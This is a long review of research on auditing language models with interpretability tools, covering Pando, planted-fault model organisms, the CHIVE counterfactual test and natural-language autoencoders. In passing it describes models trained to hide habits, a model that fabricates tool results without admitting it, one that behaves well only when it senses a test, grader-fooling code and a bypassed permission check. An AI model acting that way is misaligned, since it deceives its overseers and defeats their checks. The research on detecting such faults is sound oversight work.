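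|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient attribution | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by how distinctive they are | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores comes from the field's identity, which the investigator can already see in the input. In detecting which fields were in the rule, relevance patching reached an average AUROC of 0.90 and plain gradients 0.85, while the SAE methods and the logit lens scored about 0.50, no better than chance.

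One model said yes only to used cars. Its SAE features included ones described as "car brands and models" and "describing condition". The second is relevant, but it would be active on any advertisement that gives a car's condition, and nothing distinguished it from the other features. When the researchers ranked SAE features by gradient instead, the top ones had descriptions unrelated to cars, such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

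The measurement relies on those descriptions, so it would miss a feature that tracks the decision under a misleading label. The SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma, before any copies learned a rule, so they may have lacked features for what the new training added. The researchers didn't retrain them on the new models because of the cost and because they worried that retraining would in effect give the SAE method extra labelled answers. They trained some models on a mixture of rule-following cases and general text to keep them closer to the original, but the SAE and logit lens results stayed near the baseline.

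### Harder rules and more answers

The number of fields in the rule has a large effect on accuracy. These are the results for models without explanations:

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, relevance patching | Finding the right fields, no tool | Finding the right fields, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
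| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

The last two columns are F1 scores, which combine the share of the fields named by the investigator that were correct with the share of the correct fields that it named. With four fields, relevance patching raises F1 by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than 4. A four-field tree contains 15 tests, each with its own threshold. Ten answers are too few to determine all the thresholds, so an investigator that has identified the right fields still has to guess.

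For some debugging, naming the fields may be enough. If a developer learns that the output of a model for policy violations depends on whether logging is on, they have found something worth fixing, even if they don't know the exact rule.

Relevance patching's lead also depended on the number of labelled answers. With only three, it led by just over 10 points when the models gave false explanations or none. The gap narrowed as the researchers raised the number to 5, 10, 20 and 50. The tool helps most when answers are scarce, but anyone who can compute a model's gradients can also query the model, usually at little expense.

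The rules of the experiment also prevent the investigator from choosing or editing cases, so it can't change one field at a time, which is the obvious way to find out which fields matter. Liu and Yang's auditor of stroke models could do this through queries alone. Zhong and colleagues themselves determine the relevant fields this way, changing each one 10,000 times while holding the others fixed and checking whether the answer changes. An investigator allowed to choose a few dozen queries might well match gradient attribution at naming the fields.

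The restriction makes the comparison clean, and it is realistic where an auditor has a log of past decisions but can't create new ones, though such an auditor is unlikely to have the model's weights. The researchers are considering a version in which each method has a budget that can be used freely, but they worry that the results would then depend on who had the better strategy for choosing prompts.

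### An automated search for a better tool

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to improve on their methods. It started with an investigator that combined the model's stated reasons with plain gradients. It then changed the prompts and added or removed tools over 78 versions, which took about 25 hours and cost roughly $600.

It adopted relevance patching within five minutes. After that, it made progress mainly by using the evidence better. For example, it added a program that searched for simple rules that fitted the ten answers, and a prompt telling GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones that used SAE features, attention weights and probes.

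The final investigator scored 82.7% on the car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. It led by 1.4 points on the other subjects and by 0.8 on models with false explanations. These gains are within the margins of error, although it improved more at naming the right fields, by 2 to 5 points. The agent found no new source of information in the model's internals.

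The search also showed that noise can easily look like progress. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next, and the agent switched to a slower test with 40 models. The online recap describes a researcher who had a similar problem after tuning prompts until they worked on a few examples, then finding that the improvement was not statistically significant.

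*How to train your model organism* retrained 80 of the Pando models and shows this randomness more clearly. It ran the investigator with relevance patching five times on one model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The investigator scored between 47% and 87%, wrote a different rule nearly every time, and never found the true one. On a model with a one-field rule, all five runs scored 100%. Averaging over 240 models removes much of this variation, but a difference of one or two points between tools is still weak evidence that one is better.

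### How far the results carry

Relevance patching's lead over no tool also depends on how the models were trained. In the main experiment, the test cases used a wording that had not occurred in training. When the researchers trained car models on the same wording as the test, the lead fell from 6.3 points to 2.2 for models without explanations, and was 1.1 for models with false explanations. When both training and testing used a plain list of fields and values, the lead was 5.2 and 6.0 points, respectively. The lead was positive in every version, but its size is hard to predict for a new model.

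The models without explanations were trained only on yes-or-no answers, but according to Zhong and colleagues' recap, asking them for reasons sometimes brought out relevant information. Often, though, the replies were empty or only loosely related to the real rule. Asking raised the investigator's accuracy only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.4%.

A larger limitation is that each possible cause in Pando is a labelled group of words in the input, such as the price or the colour, which suits methods that score words. According to the recap, the gains of gradient methods may therefore be harder to reproduce in real audits, and the negative results deserve more trust than the positive ones. A habit such as flattery isn't tied to a particular word in the prompt that gradients could identify, and a fault that appears over several turns has no single yes-or-no answer to differentiate.

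Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is persuasive for the task they set, predicting a model's decisions from a known list of inputs, but less so for using SAEs to find unknown faults. Pando gives every investigator the ten candidate fields at the start, whereas the main attraction of an SAE is that it can suggest candidates nobody has thought of.

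## How the way a fault is planted changes the result

Nearly all the audits that compared tools used model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. That training can also change the rest of the model. It may leave evidence that a natural fault would not, which makes any tool that detects it look better than it is, or it may damage the model so much that a good tool finds nothing. AuditBench gave a hint of this, because its internals-based tools helped on only one of four groups of models, although all four had the same 14 habits.

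### The trace of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from invented documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice. The rest had been trained to hide a word in a guessing game or had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

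The paper introduced the Activation Difference Lens, the method that Kocher and colleagues compared with their word rankings. The researchers ran it on 10,000 web passages and measured the average change in activations, written δ below, at each of the first five positions.

δ revealed a lot about cakes, so training on cakes changed the model even where cakes don't come up. The researchers inserted δ into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and looked at the 20 words the model was most likely to produce. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of these words concerned the training subject. They also steered the fine-tuned models with δ during ordinary requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

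GPT-5 then had to identify the subject of each model's training. It got the broad subject right for 91% of the models with these readouts and five questions, 82% with the readouts alone, and 39% with 50 questions and no readouts. The agent without readouts could only send ordinary prompts, so the comparison leaves out prefilling and mass sampling, the black-box tools that did best in AuditBench.

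Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every document in a set about cakes has something to do with cakes, so a model can lower its training error by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations h to the original's activations h₀ along the direction of δ and left everything else alone:

h′ = h − ((h − h₀)·u)u, where u = δ/‖δ‖

All three tested models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the lean towards cakes is overfitting. For the third, the effect on web text was about as large as that of unrelated directions.

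Mixing 4,000 ordinary passages into the 40,000 training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so the 91% applies only to narrow fine-tuning. The method could still help someone who has downloaded a model and suspects that its publisher fine-tuned it on something narrow.

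Traces of narrow training can also appear in what a model writes, which makes black-box tools look better than they should. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined 18,584 completions from AuditBench models built on Qwen and trained on documents. About 15% mentioned PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in those documents, or its fictional maker, although no system prompt had mentioned either. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden habit as an established fact. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, for example, the flattery model answered that it was PRISM-4's way of offering personal praise.

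Leaks like these may partly explain why AuditBench's best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeds on document-trained models. The evidence is indirect because the leak rate comes from the Qwen models, while AuditBench's main results come from Llama.

### Seven recipes for the same habit

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same habits in several ways and compared how easily tools could find them. The habits were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish all its training data, and repeated the work with Gemma 3 1B.

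Six of the recipes came from three methods, each run with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. One method trains on conversations that show the habit and another on documents that describe it. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour one answer from each pair. For the seventh recipe, the researchers altered part of the data from OLMo's own DPO stage and reran that stage, which is closer to how a habit might arise during a developer's normal training.

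A model that shows its habit more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted each training recipe until the habit appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. In the OLMo models, the rates ranged from 23% to 31% for the cake facts and from 9% to 15% for Italian food. An investigator who read the models' answers to unrelated prompts could usually learn nothing about the habit. The exceptions were the submarine models trained on documents, which the researchers left out of their main results.

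The researchers then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how the network represents words from layer to layer. The tools' scores still differed widely between recipes, and the ranking of the recipes changed between habits and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent pattern was that activation oracles and steering scored lowest or second lowest on the seventh recipe. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only on the cake models, on which the tools did poorly anyway. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers moved them to an appendix.

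The researchers also trained "student" models on the answers of the models they had already made, using Gemma students for OLMo models and OLMo students for Gemma models, and again matched how often the habit appeared. The table gives the share of attempts in which an investigator with an activation oracle identified the habit.

| Models | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Average over the original recipes | 41.1% |
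| Altered DPO stage only | 10.8% |
| Students, average over all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained models | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text has an unnatural style, which the tools detect. A student learns the habit from answers in its teacher's ordinary style, so it would not learn the unnatural style.

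Their results also cast doubt on the remedy that Minder and colleagues proposed, mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons on OLMo, this lowered the activation oracles' score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with its original, and often did poorly when they couldn't. Many frontier models have no natural counterpart for such a comparison.

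### When training damages the model

A trace makes a planted fault too easy to find, but damage can have the opposite effect. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking each model against its original on general knowledge, chat quality, and the naturalness of its reasoning and activations. For activations, the check is how many of the words recovered from δ relate to the planted behaviour. For reasoning, a language model sees examples of both models' working on school maths problems and guesses which of the two wrote a new solution:

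naturalness = 2 × (1 − share of correct guesses), up to a maximum of 1

If the judge can only guess, it is right half the time and the score is 1.

*How to train your model organism* applies these checks to 80 of the released Pando models, the ones that decide whether to buy a car and give no explanation. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat score but only 46.7% of its reasoning naturalness, meaning the judge identified them about 77% of the time. Retraining all 80 with DPO on the same rules, to the same standard of accuracy, raised the averages to about 94% for chat and 88% for reasoning.

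They then ran nine of Pando's methods on both sets of models and tested whether each method improved most on the models that had recovered most. For the logit lens, the four checks explained 25% of the variation in improvement beyond what rule depth explained. Gains in general knowledge and chat quality correlated with gains in the accuracy of the recovered rule. The correlation does not establish that the damage caused the logit lens to fail, or that the logit lens would now beat an investigator with no tool.

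One model, which rejected most BMWs under a rule based on brand, price and number of seats, illustrates what may have changed. In six BMWs that it rejected, "BMW" appeared 13 times among the logit lens's top ten words before retraining and 64 times afterwards. In the two that it accepted, the word disappeared from the readout. Before retraining, the investigator usually inferred a rule about price alone and was right on 56% of new cases, but afterwards it usually included the brand and was right on 76%. Zhong and colleagues had found that the logit lens mostly shows what the input is about, but in this retrained model it also showed which fact mattered.

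Comparing each rule with itself was necessary because rules differ in difficulty. Among the released models, those with better chat scores were easier to audit with almost every method. They were also easier to audit for an investigator with no tool, who saw only ten correct answers and so could not have been helped by the quality of the model's chat. Simple rules are easier to guess and do less damage when researchers train them in, and the correlations disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how closely a single field could reproduce the rule.

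The same paper reran the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo models from the lottery study, without comparing them with their originals. The lens showed more words related to a model's habit when the model was less damaged. The training method explained most of this, because DPO models kept more of their abilities and gave clearer readouts. Yet the models from OLMo's altered DPO stage were among the hardest to read for activation oracles that use differences from the original. How easy a model is to read therefore depends on the tool as well as on how the model was trained.

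Researchers disagree about how serious the damage is. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the released models it tested had lost some ability to follow instructions and some consistency in their preferences, even when their general knowledge was nearly intact. One commenter thought only the loss of consistency might be a real problem, since a model trained to flatter or speak in verse would be expected to follow instructions less well. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports much milder damage from training on documents, then on example conversations, then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning did little further harm, and the model's abilities stayed almost intact.

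### Planted biases in medical models

To test tools on a more realistic fault, *How to train your model organism* introduces copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases. Regardless of the clinical evidence, a copy either diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, or prefers low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained the copies only to choose an answer, so when prompted to write out their reasoning, the copies still reason as the original model does. Of these copies, 163 showed their bias reliably enough to audit.

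An AI auditor read ten of a model's answers and could then question the model, including with medical cases the auditor wrote. Another language model graded the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on race and worst on age, in line with how often the models mentioned the patient's characteristic as a reason for a biased answer, which was 79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age.

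The auditor could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or SAE features. All three improved its score on race, but steering lowered it by 0.21 points on age. The tools therefore helped most where the model's written output revealed its bias, although auditors need them most when the bias is hidden. In one race audit, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor correctly reported underdosing. Without the lens, the auditor had reported only unsound departures from standard care. The model had also written that the patient's Asian origin might affect how he processed the drug, so a more careful reader could have spotted the possible racial bias without the lens.

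Steering hurt the audit by producing false evidence. One case described a patient taking valproic acid, but the steered model misidentified the drug as lithium. The auditor began to suspect a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and it did not test the patient's age in any of its steered runs. Its average score on that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

The black-box score is probably lower than it could have been, because the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns. More questions might not have been enough for the age bias, though, since the auditor asked the most about the models with that bias and still scored lowest on them.

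Damage had no consistent effect on these audits. Among the race models, those with better medical accuracy gave more relevant Jacobian lens readouts, but among the gender models, those with better chat quality gave fewer. The paper advises against routinely mixing in chat data, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Its preferred remedy is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

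W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

For one age-bias model, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, and moving the weights back towards the original restored much of the model's lost medical accuracy.

### Which earlier verdicts hold

How a fault is planted doesn't affect the classifier benchmarks. DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment and the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from ordinary models, so traces or damage from planting a fault can't explain why SAE probes did worse than linear probes.

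Some of the evidence for internal access now looks weaker. The internals-based tools' 6.7-point gain in AuditBench came on models trained on documents about a single assistant, which is the kind of training that leaves a trace. In Anthropic's blind audit, two features about reward-model biases were active on ordinary questions, which could also be a trace of the half a million documents used to plant the objective. Methods that compare a model with its original are the most vulnerable to this problem, including the word rankings of Kocher and colleagues. Those rankings held up when the researchers diluted the training data, but dilution did not reliably hide habits in the lottery study.

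Pando's positive result for relevance patching does not have this problem. Only 1.4% of the words recovered from the released models' activation differences related to their training, so the differences held almost no trace of it. The negative result for the logit lens is less secure because of the damage. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into some models' training to keep them closer to the original, but the three of these that *How to train your model organism* checked had lost about 37% of their chat score, compared with 14% for the models trained without the general text. The negative result for SAE features is firmer, since the retraining study found no significant link between recovery from damage and the features' usefulness.

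AuditBench's warning about honesty steering also held up in the age-bias audits, where steering misled a different auditor working with another base model and other training recipes.

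## Predicting faults that arose without planting

Researchers can avoid the side effects of planting faults by studying the mistakes that ordinary models already make. But nobody knows the cause of such a mistake in advance, so there is no answer key for checking a tool's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues built an answer key in August 2026 with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to see what changes it. Gemma's randomNum error, described in the first section, came from this study.

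### Finding a mistake and testing its causes

CHIVE has four steps:

1. Sample. The program collects 30 replies from the target model to each prompt. The main test used 4,714 prompts, about nine tenths of them from WildChat.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and rates how unexpected they are. If an odd behaviour appears in at least 30% of them, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single reply.
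3. Investigate. An Opus agent runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new replies, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every reply.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers averaged five such scores and kept investigations that reached 8.

The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows the results of the agent's edits to the prompt, and its last column applies the study's thresholds of 50 points for a real cause and 15 for a false lead.

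| Edit | Replies with the wrong range | Change in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters a and b | 3% | −83 | Real cause |
| Rename them range and offset | 20% | −67 | Real cause |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% | −43 | Neither |
| Rename them upper and lower | 57% | −30 | Neither |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | −13 | False lead |
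| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False lead |

The agent concluded that names suggesting the two ends of a range override Gemma's own arithmetic. Its written report is less careful than its measurements, since it counted the 43% as evidence that Gemma wasn't politely avoiding mention of a bug, although asking for bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they base their test's answers only on the measured rates.

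### The prediction test

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed that a good explanation of one answer should let a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps by having a predictor guess the model's answer to a new input, first without the explanation and then with it. Karvonen and colleagues do much the same with the output of interpretability tools.

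Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers took up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. The researchers then dropped claims whose mechanism was vague, whose effect did not recur on a second attempt, or whose edit changed several things at once. After they also balanced true and false claims, 1,294 of 4,433 remained for Gemma and 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B, the other main target.

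The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and the claim and gives a probability that the claim is true. The transcript-only baseline has nothing else to go on. Other predictors can also make up to five calls to one tool:

- The activation oracle answers a question about the activations in a chosen part of the transcript. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reported that such oracles match or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.
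- The SAE lists the 15 most active features, with their descriptions, at up to 32 word positions per call.
- The natural-language autoencoder describes the activations in free text, also at up to 32 positions per call.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this last tool, which pairs two language models. A verbalizer turns the activations h into a text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the text alone. After some initial training on summaries that another model wrote, the verbalizer earns

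reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. A text scores well if it carries enough information to rebuild the activations. Like an SAE, the tool needs no labels, but it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features. The reward does not directly check whether the text is true.

### Scores with and without the tools

These are the AUROC scores on the Gemma claims, including repeats with two other companies' models as the predictor:

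| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. Opus and GPT-5.5 scored only very slightly worse with the tools, and the paper gives two figures for the Opus loss with the autoencoder, 0.006 and 0.012. Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. Repeating the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini also matters because an Opus model ran the investigations behind the claims, which might have given an Opus predictor an advantage.

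The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers restored all the claims they had filtered out. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, the transcript-only score rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. Nor did they help on the 933 of those claims that the baseline was unsure about, where it scored 0.78.

When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also revised the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Clumsy use is therefore unlikely to explain the tools' poor results. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors had all worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious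 reason to want these tools to fail.

### Why the readouts did not help

The predictor did use the readouts. The autoencoder's readouts reversed the predictor's answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, and more than four fifths of these reversals were towards "no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't, an overall drop of about two points.

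To predict the result of an edit, the predictor needs to know whether the edited part of the prompt (the cue) causes the behaviour. The readouts almost always mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but the transcript already shows them. A language model searched the autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that the cue caused the behaviour, and found one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every position in the transcript, instead of only the positions the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%, so better choices of position would hardly have helped.

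Weaker hints were more common. The descriptions contained some support for the link in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, these hints predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding them to that predictor's predictions changed the AUROC by 0.001.

An example from an earlier run shows how the tool could help. A user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit did not change Gemma's advice.

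In the other example, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Its probability fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when it should have risen.

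The descriptions also contain invented claims, which add to the noise. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four published autoencoders, apparently including the one used in the Gemma test. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% of the claims in that autoencoder's descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that read only them could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 98% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their measure may penalize correct descriptions, because the autoencoders are meant to reveal thoughts that the text leaves unstated.

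In Pando, too, gradient methods identified the fields that mattered, but SAE features did not. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some support for the first possibility. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose a wrong answer, a judge read the autoencoder's description at the last mark and estimated whether the mark had caused the error. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. It also didn't improve with changes that raised most of the other scores, such as giving the autoencoder activations from many layers. Citing CHIVE, they suggest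 that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

Planted faults can be easier to investigate because planting leaves traces. An investigator looking for a model's secret word can list the concepts active at the start of the reply and pick out one that the prompt never mentions. The cause of a natural mistake is usually one part of the prompt among many others that are just as visible. A reader of the study's forum version also suggested that some mistakes may be plain correlations from the training data, with little reasoning behind them for a tool to detect. Qwen3-8B's habit of choosing *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows may be one such case. The model chose the show in all 30 replies when it was listed first and in 4 of 30 when it was listed last, though in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity.

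### What the test leaves out

Anyone who can query the model can answer CHIVE's questions at low cost by testing the edit on it. At Anthropic's prices, each investigation for the main test used about $1.90 of Opus, with $0.20 spent on screening, $0.96 on experiments and $0.75 on verification. This excludes the cost of running the target model. The lighter investigations used for training data cost about $0.90 each, and the researchers report that a cheaper investigator, Qwen3.5-397B, produced successful investigations for under a tenth of the Opus cost. A developer who wants to know why a model makes a particular mistake would usually do better to start with such experiments than with activations.

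Marks, who supervised the project, commented on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, about how well CHIVE represents questions that counterfactual experiments can't settle. He called it a fair test, said he had thought the tools might help with it, and said the result lowered his opinion of them. But he had never expected them to be most useful here. His example of a better case is a model that avoids harming someone only because it recognises, without saying so, that it is being tested. Checking that by experiment would require a test realistic enough to fool the model, and a convincing chance to kill a person is hard to stage. His other example is a model that knows its answer is subtly wrong when no human can see the flaw.

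Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, and the filters favour those with one clear cause that a single edit can remove. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a better-defined representation for the tools to read. This could be right, but they add that the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes is not encouraging for harder ones.

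The rules excluded every tool that intervenes on the model. A predictor that could steer the model or patch its activations would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study therefore provides no evidence against steering or activation patching, which investigators could use outside the test. The best possible score is also unknown, because some results may be impossible to predict without an experiment, and missing those would not be a flaw in the tool.

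Investigators often ask what a model believed or intended, which is a different question from what would have changed its behaviour. Anthropic, for example, uses interpretability tools to judge whether a model knew it was concealing something. Bazzani and Mossing report more encouraging results on this question. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the result as fake. The false-alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. However, the scores varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing versions of the autoencoder.

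Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal things that a model has inferred but can't report. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language, a book's period or a blogger's age from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, which leaves less for the descriptions to add. The sensible baseline for such a readout is therefore the strongest available reader of the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most published investigations lack this comparison.

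They also argue that claims about what a model believes usually imply a prediction. Learning that a model thought its bypass of a permission check was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought otherwise. They still value the tools as a source of evidence about internal states, but think causal claims based on this evidence should be treated as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

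CHIVE supplies the predictor with a possible cause, but supporters of interpretability tools often recommend them for coming up with causes. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools help much with this once someone has noticed a behaviour. They took the four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the autoencoder to explain a behaviour, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Opus models for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every case and model. For the English prompt that drew a Russian reply, Opus 4.1 guessed malformed training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and there were only four cases, but the test is easy to repeat and would be a useful check on any claim that a tool led to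 a new hypothesis. It doesn't cover searches through many transcripts for behaviour that nobody has noticed.

### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would have changed their behaviour. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also became better at judging whether a hint in a prompt had decided their answer, which the training had not covered. Training them to write out the causes in full worked less well, because their explanations were confident and often wrong. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones.

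The trained models may have learned only how they tend to behave, which an outsider could also learn. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign that a model draws on private knowledge of its internal state.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about the model's ordinary replies, such as whether it flattered the user or cheated on a coding task. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 across five kinds of test, while two larger models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647. An outside model that only read the transcripts, without this training, scored 0.828. The training may therefore have suited the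 larger models badly, and the gap between them and the observer probably overstates the benefit of sharing the model's weights. A second stage of training used CHIVE-style predictions, among other tasks, to teach the observer to reason before answering. With reasoning, it scored 0.823, and an outside model that reasoned over the transcripts scored 0.822.

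## Developers' reports of debugging their own models

AI developers also use interpretability tools on models they are about to release, and they publish some of what they find. A published case can show that a tool gave a useful lead on a real fault if someone confirmed the lead another way. It can't show that the tool was needed unless someone also tried a simpler method. It also can't show how often the tool fails, because readers don't learn how many other investigations found nothing useful.

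### Replies in the wrong language

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found malformed training examples that had made the model answer in Russian. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural-language autoencoder on one of these conversations. The prompt mentioned vodka, a possible cue for Russian, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

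They then counted how often the descriptions named each language in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The language Opus eventually used was mentioned steadily from well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool was not just naming foreign languages at random.

Opus seemed to decide what a user's "real" language was from very weak evidence. The researchers suspected it had learned this from mismatched prompts and replies in the training data, and they later found the malformed examples. They treat this as confirmation, but don't report retraining the model on corrected data to see whether the problem went away. The AuditBench researchers did so with their own faulty data.

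The tool produced a correct lead here, but a simpler method was available. A program that labels the language of each prompt and reply in the training data would have listed the mismatched pairs, and the symptom was reason enough to run that check. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the older Claude models given only a description of the symptom also tended to guess malformed data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the autoencoder was valuable because nobody had to ask it a question. An activation oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker might have guessed yes. That is a good reason to prefer one internals-based tool to another, but it doesn't show that either is better than searching the data.

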